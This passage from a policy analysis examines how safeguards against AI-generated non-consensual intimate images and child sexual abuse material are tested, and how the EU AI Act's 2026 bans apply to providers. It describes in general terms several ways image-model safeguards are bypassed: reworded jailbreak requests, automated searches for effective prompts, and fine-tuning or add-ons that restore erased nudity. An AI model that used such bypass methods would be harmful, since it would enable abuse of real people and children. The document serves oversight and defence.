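Testers can study NCII safeguards without victimizing anyone by using photographs of consenting colleagues, as Reuters did, or images of people who don't exist. For CSAM, consent makes no difference, and the test itself may be a crime.

In *Safety by Design*, a Thorn progress report by Portnoff and Simpson (2025), Meta says that the American ban on creating CSAM, which also covers attempts, limits its red teaming. Google says that it tests "to the extent legally permissible". In October 2025, Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a summary of the first year's progress, called for public-private partnerships that would let testers work lawfully. In 2026, Kale and colleagues still described the American ban as an obstacle.

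Researchers can test a safeguard on a harmless stand-in for child sexual abuse material, as Creţu and colleagues did with images of children wearing glasses. They acknowledge that the real material is more complex. For example, their pictures all showed faces, while real abuse images may not. A more complex stand-in might be more realistic, but even an unfiltered model might then need a larger training dataset to draw it.

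Researchers also can't check how well results for glasses, the stand-in, predict results for CSAM, because that would mean generating CSAM. Failing to stop the stand-in is good reason to doubt a safeguard, but a safeguard that stops it might still fail against CSAM.

Another answer is to give selected testers legal protection. In November 2025, the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorize AI developers and child-safety organizations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), to test whether models can generate CSAM. Testers could then measure the actual risk, though the scheme would require strict rules on who sees the images and how testers destroy them. It would do little for independent researchers without authorization.

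The European Union's 2026 amendment to the AI Act bans certain AI systems that generate CSAM. According to Recital 13, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the ban should not prevent red teaming to check whether a system complies, where national law provides a "without right" defense. This is narrower than a general permission, because recitals explain a law but don't bind on their own, and a tester still needs a defense under the criminal law of the country concerned.

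Thorn (2025) also wrote a protocol with the AI Security Institute for preventing AI-generated CSAM. It covers moderation and how models are trained, released and hosted. Shared guidance could make developers' practices more consistent, but it can't protect testers from prosecution.

### Monitoring after release

After release, many more people look for weaknesses than any company can hire. Clymer and colleagues therefore want red teaming to continue while the product is in use, and want testers to search the internet for bypasses that others have found. A company can also pay outsiders who report bypasses.

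Misuse reports show what tests have missed, but the number of reports is hard to interpret. It may rise because abuse is increasing or because the company has made reporting easier, and it leaves out the many victims who never find out that a picture exists. The company would get a steadier measure by sending the same test requests to the live service every week, as long as it also added new requests.

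Repair time is easier to interpret. If a shared bypass produces 200 abusive pictures an hour, repairing it in six hours allows 1,200 pictures, and repairing it in 30 days allows 144,000. The company should count from the first report, because starting when an engineer confirms the problem would hide delays in the reporting system. It should also check that the repair stops variations of the bypass, not just the exact request in the report.

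Outside auditors would need access to logs, filter settings and earlier test results to check these figures. Otherwise, they would have to rely on what the company chose to show them.

Most of this is impossible with a downloaded model. Its developer can look for abusive variants on public sites and ask the sites to remove them, but can't see what people do on their own computers. If the developer finds a weakness, it can only fix the next version and warn the companies it knows are using the model.

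### What Black Forest Labs tested

Black Forest Labs' tests of its FLUX.2 models had several features that a strong evaluation needs. The company hired an outside firm, Cinder, to test early, intermediate and final versions of five open-weight models for NCII and CSAM vulnerabilities. The roughly 3,800 prompts included direct requests, disguised requests and attempts to alter uploaded photographs, and human reviewers classified the results.

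According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]*, the documentation for the largest of the five, the company ran a final test on the version it proposed to release and based its release decision partly on the results. The test used about 2,800 prompts and included a comparison with other companies' models. Testing the proposed version matters because an earlier version's score might not apply to it.

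Black Forest Labs reports that its models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open-weight models, and that safety training reduced vulnerabilities by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions. These are relative figures. The published chart compares every model with the worst performer, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0, but the company doesn't say how often that model failed.

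Hunyuan's own failure rate makes a large difference. If Hunyuan failed on 60% of the prompts, a model with a tenth of its failure rate would fail on 6%, and a user would need 49 independent attempts for a 95% chance of at least one failure. Someone with a downloaded copy might make that many in an evening. If Hunyuan failed on 5%, the better model would fail on 0.5%, and the user would need 598 attempts.

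Black Forest Labs also doesn't say how the 2,800 prompts were divided among the five models and two kinds of harm. If they were split equally, each combination would get 280, so even a perfect score would only rule out failure rates above about 1%. The company doesn't give separate results for NCII and CSAM or explain how the testers dealt with the legal limits on trying to elicit CSAM.

The largest gap is resistance to fine-tuning, which Black Forest Labs says the evaluation could not directly measure. The company expects its safeguards to be harder to remove than those in other models. That may be true, but the tests provide no evidence for it. Users do modify FLUX.2 [dev]. Its Hugging Face page lists 16 add-ons and 19 fine-tuned versions, as well as 223,253 downloads in one month.

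Follow-up tests by Cinder suggested that standard moderation could nearly eliminate the remaining vulnerabilities, but this evidence is useful only where the filters stay in place. The license requires filters or manual review, and Black Forest Labs says it may contact known deployers at random to check. It also monitors for misuse and sends takedown requests, but gives no figures for checks, misuse reports or repair times.

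The FLUX.2 results don't automatically apply to newer models, so FLUX 3 needs its own tests. DataNorth's *Black Forest Labs releases FLUX 3* (2026) reports that a video version entered early access in July, with an image version due within weeks.

### What the Safety by Design reports contain

Thorn and All Tech Is Human started the Safety by Design initiative in April 2024. Companies that joined promised to consider child safety when they develop, release and maintain AI models, and to publish their progress. The first annual report covers 11 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Stability AI and Civitai.

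The companies also promised to test their models' ability to produce CSAM, as far as the law allows. Google, which gives the most detail, developed more than 19,000 adversarial prompts and evaluated over 700,000 responses in 2024, from models that produce text, images, video or audio. It doesn't report how many responses failed or how many were images. If they were all independent tests of a single product, and none failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about four per million.

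OpenAI reports a "multi-layered approach" to testing but gives no numbers. Meta believes its testing is highly effective but has not published results that would let anyone check. Metaphysic, which makes AI video for film studios, had carried out two practice exercises but had not yet made red teaming a regular part of development.

For some companies, Portnoff and Simpson also compare what the company reports with what it promised. They find no gap for Civitai on stress testing, because Civitai doesn't develop its own models. The finding means Civitai kept its promise on this point, but it doesn't show that anyone tested the many models its users had uploaded.

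Thorn did not audit any of the information. CISPA, a German cybersecurity research center, quotes Creţu calling for developers to evaluate their safeguards transparently and share the results. She says many companies publicly support child-safety recommendations without revealing which measures they use or how well those measures work.

Thorn counts hundreds of thousands of blocked attempts among the initiative's successes and concludes that Safety by Design is effective when companies implement it rigorously. The blocks probably did prevent some abuse, but the count leaves out the attempts that got through. A filter that blocks 300,000 attempts could miss another 3,000 or another 300,000. The count also rises when more people try.

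Thorn recommends independent evaluation and wants developers of open-weight models to document their misuse tests. Neither Black Forest Labs nor any company in the report's stress-testing section published the share of its tests that produced prohibited images, or showed how well its safeguards withstand fine-tuning.

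## What does the law now require of providers?

Since December 2, 2026, a company that offers an image generator in the European Union without adequate safeguards can be fined €35 million or more. The rules come from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added two bans to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, one concerning non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and one concerning child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Both also apply to companies based outside the EU if they offer their systems there.

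### What the bans cover

The NCII ban, Article 5(1)(ba), covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's consent. Consent must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit" and must cover the making of that material, so posing for a nude photograph does not count as consent to an AI-generated one.

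The European Parliament and Council explain these terms in recital 12, part of the law's non-binding introduction. Intimate parts include the genitals, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. A depiction is realistic if the person's face, voice or body seems credible, even if the body isn't accurate, which matters because nudify apps invent whatever the clothes were hiding. The ban doesn't cover nudes of invented adults or cartoonish depictions.

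The ban also leaves out pictures of partly undressed people, as long as no intimate parts are visible and nothing sexually explicit is going on. While lawmakers were still negotiating, Seck and Maier (2026) warned in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* that the ban would not cover many of Grok's bikini pictures, and the final version has the same gap. It presumably does not cover the picture that Grok allegedly made of Amani Al-Khatahtbeh without her hijab either, although victims can still rely on national laws on privacy and image rights.

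Under Article 5(1b), a system may also make minor edits to an existing nude photograph, such as brightening it or changing the background, because these do not expose more of the body. The system may not remove any remaining clothing.

The CSAM ban, Article 5(1)(bb), takes its definition from a 2011 directive on child sexual abuse. It applies regardless of consent and even if the child isn't real. The directive also covers people who appear to be children, so a provider can't argue that an invented figure has no age. The only exception is the "without right" defense, which can protect authorized testers and criminal investigators.

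### How the test for providers works

A provider is the company or person that puts an AI system on the market or into service, whether for a fee or for free. Article 5(1a) limits the bans on providers to two situations.

In one case, the system is intended to produce the prohibited material. A website that advertises that it can undress women in photographs is banned on this ground alone, however well it filters other content. A service for adults who want sexual pictures of themselves could be lawful, but under recital 12 it needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown.

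The other situation concerns general products, such as photo editors and chatbots. Here a regulator has to establish that the prohibited material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get "without requiring significant technical modification". The regulator must also establish that the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent that outcome reliably and to correct observed or reported misuse.

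After Grok, the provider of a photo editor that can draw nude bodies could hardly call this misuse unforeseeable. It is less clear when an outcome counts as reproducible. The regulation sets no threshold, though an outcome that a request produces half the time surely qualifies and one that it produces once in a million attempts probably doesn't. It is also unclear whether testers should measure reproducibility with the filters on or off. The article treats the system's capabilities and its safeguards as separate questions, which suggests that testers should switch the filters off when they measure it.

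Recital 12's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and images, restricting use, detecting abuse and letting people report it. The list covers both prevention and moderation after the fact, and treats filters as one safeguard among several. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of prohibited material.

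The word "demonstrably" means that a provider needs evidence that its filter reduces harmful images, and proof that it installed one is not enough. The standard will also rise over time because it is tied to the state of the art. A list of blocked words might have been reasonable in 2022, but it would be hard to defend now that large companies check the request, the uploaded photograph and the finished picture together.

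Article 5 and recital 12 don't quite match, though. The article requires safeguards to "reliably prevent" the outcome, while under the recital it can be enough to reduce it sufficiently. A provider that cut the bypass rate from 50% to 0.5% could fairly claim a 99% reduction. But if users made a million prohibited requests, 5,000 would still succeed, and a regulator could fairly call the safeguards unreliable. Only the article is binding, but no safeguard is perfect, so a court will probably have to accept some failures.

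Providers also have to plan for jailbreaks. Recital 12 covers foreseeable circumvention that requires no significant technical modification, and rewording a request requires none. One successful jailbreak wouldn't prove that the safeguards were inadequate, but the provider must take reasonable corrective measures once it learns of the jailbreak. Under recital 12, which measures are reasonable depends partly on how the provider released the system.

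### The narrower rule for users

A deployer, meaning a party that uses an AI system, breaks the ban only if it deliberately uses the system to make the prohibited material. An advertising agency that retouches landscapes with a badly protected editor doesn't break the ban, even if the editor produces a nude by accident, though the editor's provider may be breaking the law. If an employee deliberately uses the editor to make a client appear nude in a photograph, the agency could be liable, whether or not the employee had to get around a filter.

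The ban's effect on people at home is less clear. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, a Swedish commentary critical of the law, writes that anyone who generates such a picture on a home computer directly violates Article 5. That seems doubtful, because the ban on use applies to deployers, and the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. Alexandersson adds that cases against private individuals will usually fall under national criminal law, which differs from country to country.

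### A hosted editor with an untested filter

Suppose a company runs a photo editor on a model that can draw nude bodies. The company filters both requests and finished pictures but has never tested either filter.

The company intends the editor for holiday photographs, so it isn't banned for its purpose. But the editor accepts pictures of real people, the model can produce harmful images of them, and a user needs no technical skill to type a request. Such images are therefore foreseeable, and they are reproducible if testers switch off the filters. The case then depends on whether the filters are adequate.

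If a regulator uploads photographs of consenting colleagues and gets a nude picture in 12 of 100 attempts, the company is in serious legal trouble. If the regulator gets none, the filters may have been adequate, although 100 attempts without a failure can only rule out a failure rate above about 3%. Compliance with Article 5 depends on the system's safeguards, so an untested filter that works well might satisfy it. The company would still have taken a large risk, because it couldn't have known before launch that the filter worked and would have had no evidence to show the regulator.

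It is unclear how much evidence a provider needs before launch, because Article 5 doesn't require a particular test, a minimum number of requests or publication of the results. The company would be in a better position if it had tested the whole editor with adaptive red teaming, recorded the bypass rate and fixed the flaws the testers found. It would also need a way for victims to report pictures, since a provider has to correct misuse as well as try to prevent it.

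The law is harder to apply to persistent attackers. In the *RISE* study, software needed thousands of image generations to find the most effective requests. This search doesn't modify the service, so a provider can't easily call it "significant technical modification", but it could argue that so much effort was not reasonably foreseeable. The study's success rates alone wouldn't prove a violation, because they measure nudity in general and the NCII ban covers only identifiable people.

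### An open-weight model that a stranger fine-tunes

Suppose a developer filters pornography out of its training data, erases nudity from the weights, tests the result and offers the model for download. A stranger then trains the model on pornography and uploads the altered version to a sharing site.

The AI Act exempts some open-source systems, but as Alexandersson points out, the exemption doesn't cover practices banned by Article 5. The original developer's best defense is that its model produced nudity only after significant technical modification. The regulation doesn't define "significant", so a court could look at how much the model changed or at how hard it was to change. Retraining the weights sounds significant by the first test but less so by the second, since training a LoRA add-on can take less than an hour and later users only have to download the file.

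A different part of the AI Act has a numerical threshold for modifications. According to *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the original took 90,000 hours on a graphics processor, the threshold would be 30,000 hours. A LoRA add-on that took one hour would be far below it. But this threshold determines who must meet the general duties for such models, and Article 5 does not apply it to the new bans. Applying it to them would make little sense, since almost no fine-tuning would then count as significant.

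The developer would have a much weaker defense if its only safeguard had been a filter supplied alongside the weights, because leaving out a filter takes little skill and doesn't change the model. The developer could also have trouble defending itself if ordinary fine-tuning restored a model's ability to generate nudity. This happened when researchers took several models from which nudity had been erased and trained them on four photographs of a dog. A regulator could call such training foreseeable.

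Once the altered version appears, the developer can't repair copies that other people hold, so asking the site to take that version down and fixing the problem in the next release might count as reasonable corrective measures.

The stranger's position is worse, because the altered model exists to make pornography. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, writes that someone who deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, is liable for the result as a new system. This fits the general definition of a provider, although it isn't explicit in Article 5. The stranger might say that the altered model is for pictures of invented adults, which the NCII ban doesn't cover. A regulator would then have to show that it was intended for pictures of real people, or that it could readily undress them and lacked adequate safeguards.

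Whether the bans apply may also depend on what the stranger uploaded. The bans cover AI systems, and the AI Act treats a model as one component of a system, which also needs something like a user interface. A ready-to-run program is therefore closer to a system than a file of weights is. Alexandersson acknowledges that the bans may not cover weights in the same way, but then treats sharing an add-on made for undressing people as plainly illegal. That may be right, but the wording doesn't settle it.

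It is even harder to apply the law to likeness add-ons when a user combines one with someone else's pornographic model. A person who does this at home may not count as a provider or a deployer, and neither the uploader of the add-on nor the uploader of the model made a complete tool for undressing anyone.

### An app built on the altered model

If a small company then builds a phone app on the stranger's version and runs it on rented computers, the app is clearly an AI system, and the company that offers it is the provider.

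If the company advertises the app as a way to see classmates naked, that purpose is enough to ban it. If it calls the app a photo editor, a regulator would look at what the app can do. The model draws nudity on request and the app accepts photographs, so the company needs adequate safeguards of its own. It can't rely on the original developer's work, because the stranger undid it before the company built its app. Stan reports that only 3% of the image tools AI Forensics examined on Hugging Face had any moderation, so a company that builds on what it finds there should expect to do the screening itself.

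If the company had bought access to a hosted model instead, the question under Article 5 would still be whether the app as a whole has adequate safeguards. It is less certain how a regulator would divide the blame if the filters worked in the model provider's own product but the app company had loosened them.

Customers who use the app for holiday cards don't break the ban. The host, the payment processor and the app store aren't providers of the app, so helping the company do business doesn't bring them under Article 5. Regulators would have to use other laws against them.

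### The Commission's draft guidelines

The European Commission published draft guidelines on the new bans the day they took effect and is accepting comments until January 8, 2027. The consultation covers systems that generate either non-consensual intimate material or CSAM, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). The Commission says the guidelines explain how the bans apply, but they are still a draft, and providers already have to comply with the bans.

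The Commission's February 2025 guidelines cover the older bans in Article 5. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that they don't cover the new ones. They may still indicate how the Commission thinks. *Artificial Intelligence Annual Guide 2025* (2025), from the Irish law firm MHC, reports that the guidelines apply to general-purpose systems as well as specialized ones. Under the guidelines, providers are responsible for keeping a system off the market if people are "reasonably likely" to use it in a banned way, and are expected to build in safeguards where feasible.

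The final guidelines could settle much of the uncertainty in the three cases. The most useful additions would be a definition of significant modification, a rule for weights and add-ons that people share without an app, and a description of the tests a provider should run. Such guidelines are the Commission's interpretation, however, and don't bind the courts.

### Who enforces the bans

Violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or, for a company, up to 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's December 2 announcement, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. For companies with a turnover above €500 million, the percentage sets the higher limit. People can also complain to the authorities or go directly to court.

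National authorities share supervision with the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The AI Office generally supervises a system if one company or corporate group made both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. The Commission is also responsible for systems embedded in very large platforms and search engines. These rules would put Grok on X under EU-level supervision, while a small nudify site that runs someone else's open-weight model would normally fall to a national authority.

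In Germany, that authority is the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur). Köver cites a report that it received more than 40 new positions for its AI work, which covers far more than nudify apps. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act on a system the office supervises, the office has up to four months just to say whether it will. If it took the full four months during a surge as fast as Grok's, it would respond long after most of the damage was done.

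For AI systems inside very large platforms, regulators are supposed to start with the risk assessments the platform has already made under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. This approach is weak when those assessments leave out the AI system, as X's left out Grok. The AI Office can still investigate for itself.

The European Commission also used the Digital Services Act to question companies that help people find nudify apps. It asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they had assessed the risks, including the risk of fueling gender-based violence, and what they were doing to stop the apps from spreading. It also asked how they keep users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps. These requests for information don't mean that the Commission has found a violation.

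Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reports that nine of the biggest nudify sites were still online on the ban's first day, and that most of the biggest were accessible in at least two EU countries. Millions of people in the EU still visit them. The sites' safeguards couldn't be verified from outside, so it isn't certain that every site was violating the ban. A first-day count is also weak evidence of whether enforcement will work later.

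### The dispute over the standard

Seck and Maier supported the idea of a ban but thought the proposals said too little about which safeguards would be sufficient. They wanted providers to explain in detail how their safeguards work and how effective they should be, so that independent experts could check. The final version improves on the proposals by including a list of examples and the word "demonstrably". But Article 5 doesn't require providers to publish their evidence, so outsiders may be no better able to check it than before.

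A numerical limit would be easier to apply, but it would give companies a reason to choose easy test requests, and a limit suited to a hosted service might be meaningless for downloaded weights. There is a good case for a flexible standard if regulators soon publish examples of what passes and what fails. Until then, an honest company with a bypass rate of 0.5% can't be sure whether it is complying.

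That uncertainty could hurt lawful users. Alexandersson expects providers to block too much, because they would rather refuse harmless requests than risk an enormous fine. That incentive exists because providers can be fined under Article 5 for missing a nude but not for wrongly blocking a swimwear advertisement. Seck and Maier also warned of a trade-off between blocking harmful pictures and allowing lawful ones.

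The European Parliament and Council argue that the bans are justified limits on free expression because they are narrow. The NCII ban covers only realistic pictures of identifiable people who haven't consented, and recital 12 explicitly allows virtual fitting rooms and medical images. This answers the objection that the law forbids too much, but providers can still block more than the law forbids. Complaints about Google's image filter suggest that some were already doing so before the ban.

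Alexandersson also objects that the EU now regulates what technology is able to create, not only what people may spread. Under Recital 12, the bans should not stop providers from developing the ability to make images, which partly answers the objection. A company that hosts its model can keep this ability and put safeguards around it. The objection is stronger for open-weight models, because any safeguard outside the model is easy to remove, so a cautious developer may have to remove some of the ability as well.

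Checking consent also creates a privacy problem. Seck and Maier point out that it may require people to identify themselves, which is especially risky for sex workers. The final version reduces this problem by expecting proof of consent only from systems intended for intimate pictures of real people, so an ordinary photo editor can block nudity instead of collecting identity documents. But a small service for consenting adults would have to store very sensitive records, and a leak could do the kind of harm the law is meant to prevent.

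In *Addition to the AI Act*, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) of AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organization that supported the ban, argued for limiting providers' liability for jailbreaks. They wanted providers to test and improve their safeguards continually, but not to be liable when someone bypassed good ones with considerable effort. If a third party removed the safeguards, they thought that person should be responsible, not the developer of the original model.

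Lawmakers adopted much of this approach, but they measured circumvention by technical modification instead of effort. Someone can spend days rewording requests to a hosted service without modifying anything, while a beginner with open weights may need only minutes to add a file that changes the model considerably. Effort seems the better measure because it is more closely related to how many people will succeed. A regulator could still consider effort when deciding what misuse was reasonably foreseeable.

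Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann also proposed that image editors obtain the consent of every real person shown, with exceptions for art and satire. The final bans don't go that far. Their proposal would have covered the bikini pictures, but it would also have required permission from everyone in the background of a holiday photograph.

Some critics worried most about open-source developers. *Next steps AI Omnibus* (2026), from the European consumer organization BEUC, called for a careful assessment in case the ban affected the legality of open-source general-purpose models. According to Köver, civil-society groups feared that broad liability would hold back research and strengthen the large companies that already dominate the market. The final version reduces this risk for developers that test their models and release them with durable safeguards. Developers that release a capable model with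 only a removable filter are still at risk, which is probably appropriate.

Rules that are too strict could also push users towards anonymous developers abroad, as Alexandersson warns. Some users will surely switch, but the experience with Stable Diffusion 2.x suggests that even moderate inconvenience deters many.

Supporters think the harm justifies these costs. Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* credits Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, with leading the work on the ban. The Greens/EFA group in the Parliament now wants authorities to enforce it. Its *Protect women from AI nudifier apps* cites research that found sexualized deepfakes of 147 European politicians, 138 of them women.

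AlgorithmWatch and other rights groups later objected to how lawmakers passed the bans. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* calls the harms real and severe, but criticizes lawmakers for adding the bans to a package that was presented as technical simplification and also delayed other safeguards. This is a reasonable criticism of the package, though it isn't an argument against the bans.

### Preventing pictures and removing them

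The new bans are meant to stop prohibited pictures from being made, but they don't give victims a way to get existing pictures taken down. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), by INHOPE, a network of hotlines that handle reports of child sexual abuse material, stresses that banning a system doesn't remove what is already circulating.

Removal in the EU depends mainly on the Digital Services Act. Platforms must act on illegal content once they know about it, but they have no fixed deadline, as Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) note in *Targeted and Ignored*. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 in or associated with sexual deepfakes. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the Parliament's female members. The count includes search results that remained after a page had gone. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated pictures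 that were still online.

Shultz and colleagues report that the United States and Britain now require platforms to remove AI-generated non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours. The US requirement comes from the Take It Down Act of 2025, which also makes publishing such images a federal crime. Its removal duty applies to platforms where users share content, so it doesn't require the developer of an image model to test a filter or erase a concept from the model. Britain has also made it a crime to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, but that law applies to the person who makes the image.

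In Australia, the eSafety Commissioner, the online safety regulator, can order a service to take down an intimate image within 24 hours. An industry standard also requires some generative AI services and model-sharing sites to reduce the risk that people will use them to make CSAM.

Minnesota has gone further than US federal law with a ban that, like the EU's bans, covers nudification tools as well as the images they produce. xAI has challenged the Minnesota ban.

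A 48-hour deadline can still leave a picture online for much longer than two days. Suppose someone posts a fake nude of a coworker on Monday morning. She finds and reports it on Thursday morning, and the platform removes it on Saturday morning. The platform has met its deadline, but her colleagues have had five days to see and save the picture. If people share it only in a private chat, she may never know to report it.

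Shultz and colleagues therefore want regulators to act on their own initiative instead of waiting for victims. They also want rules on the misuse of open-weight models and for the companies the tools rely on, including hosts, payment providers and app stores. Search engines would have to remove every result for a website once authorities had seized it. These proposals would make nudify apps harder to find and pay for, even when regulators couldn't identify the people running them.
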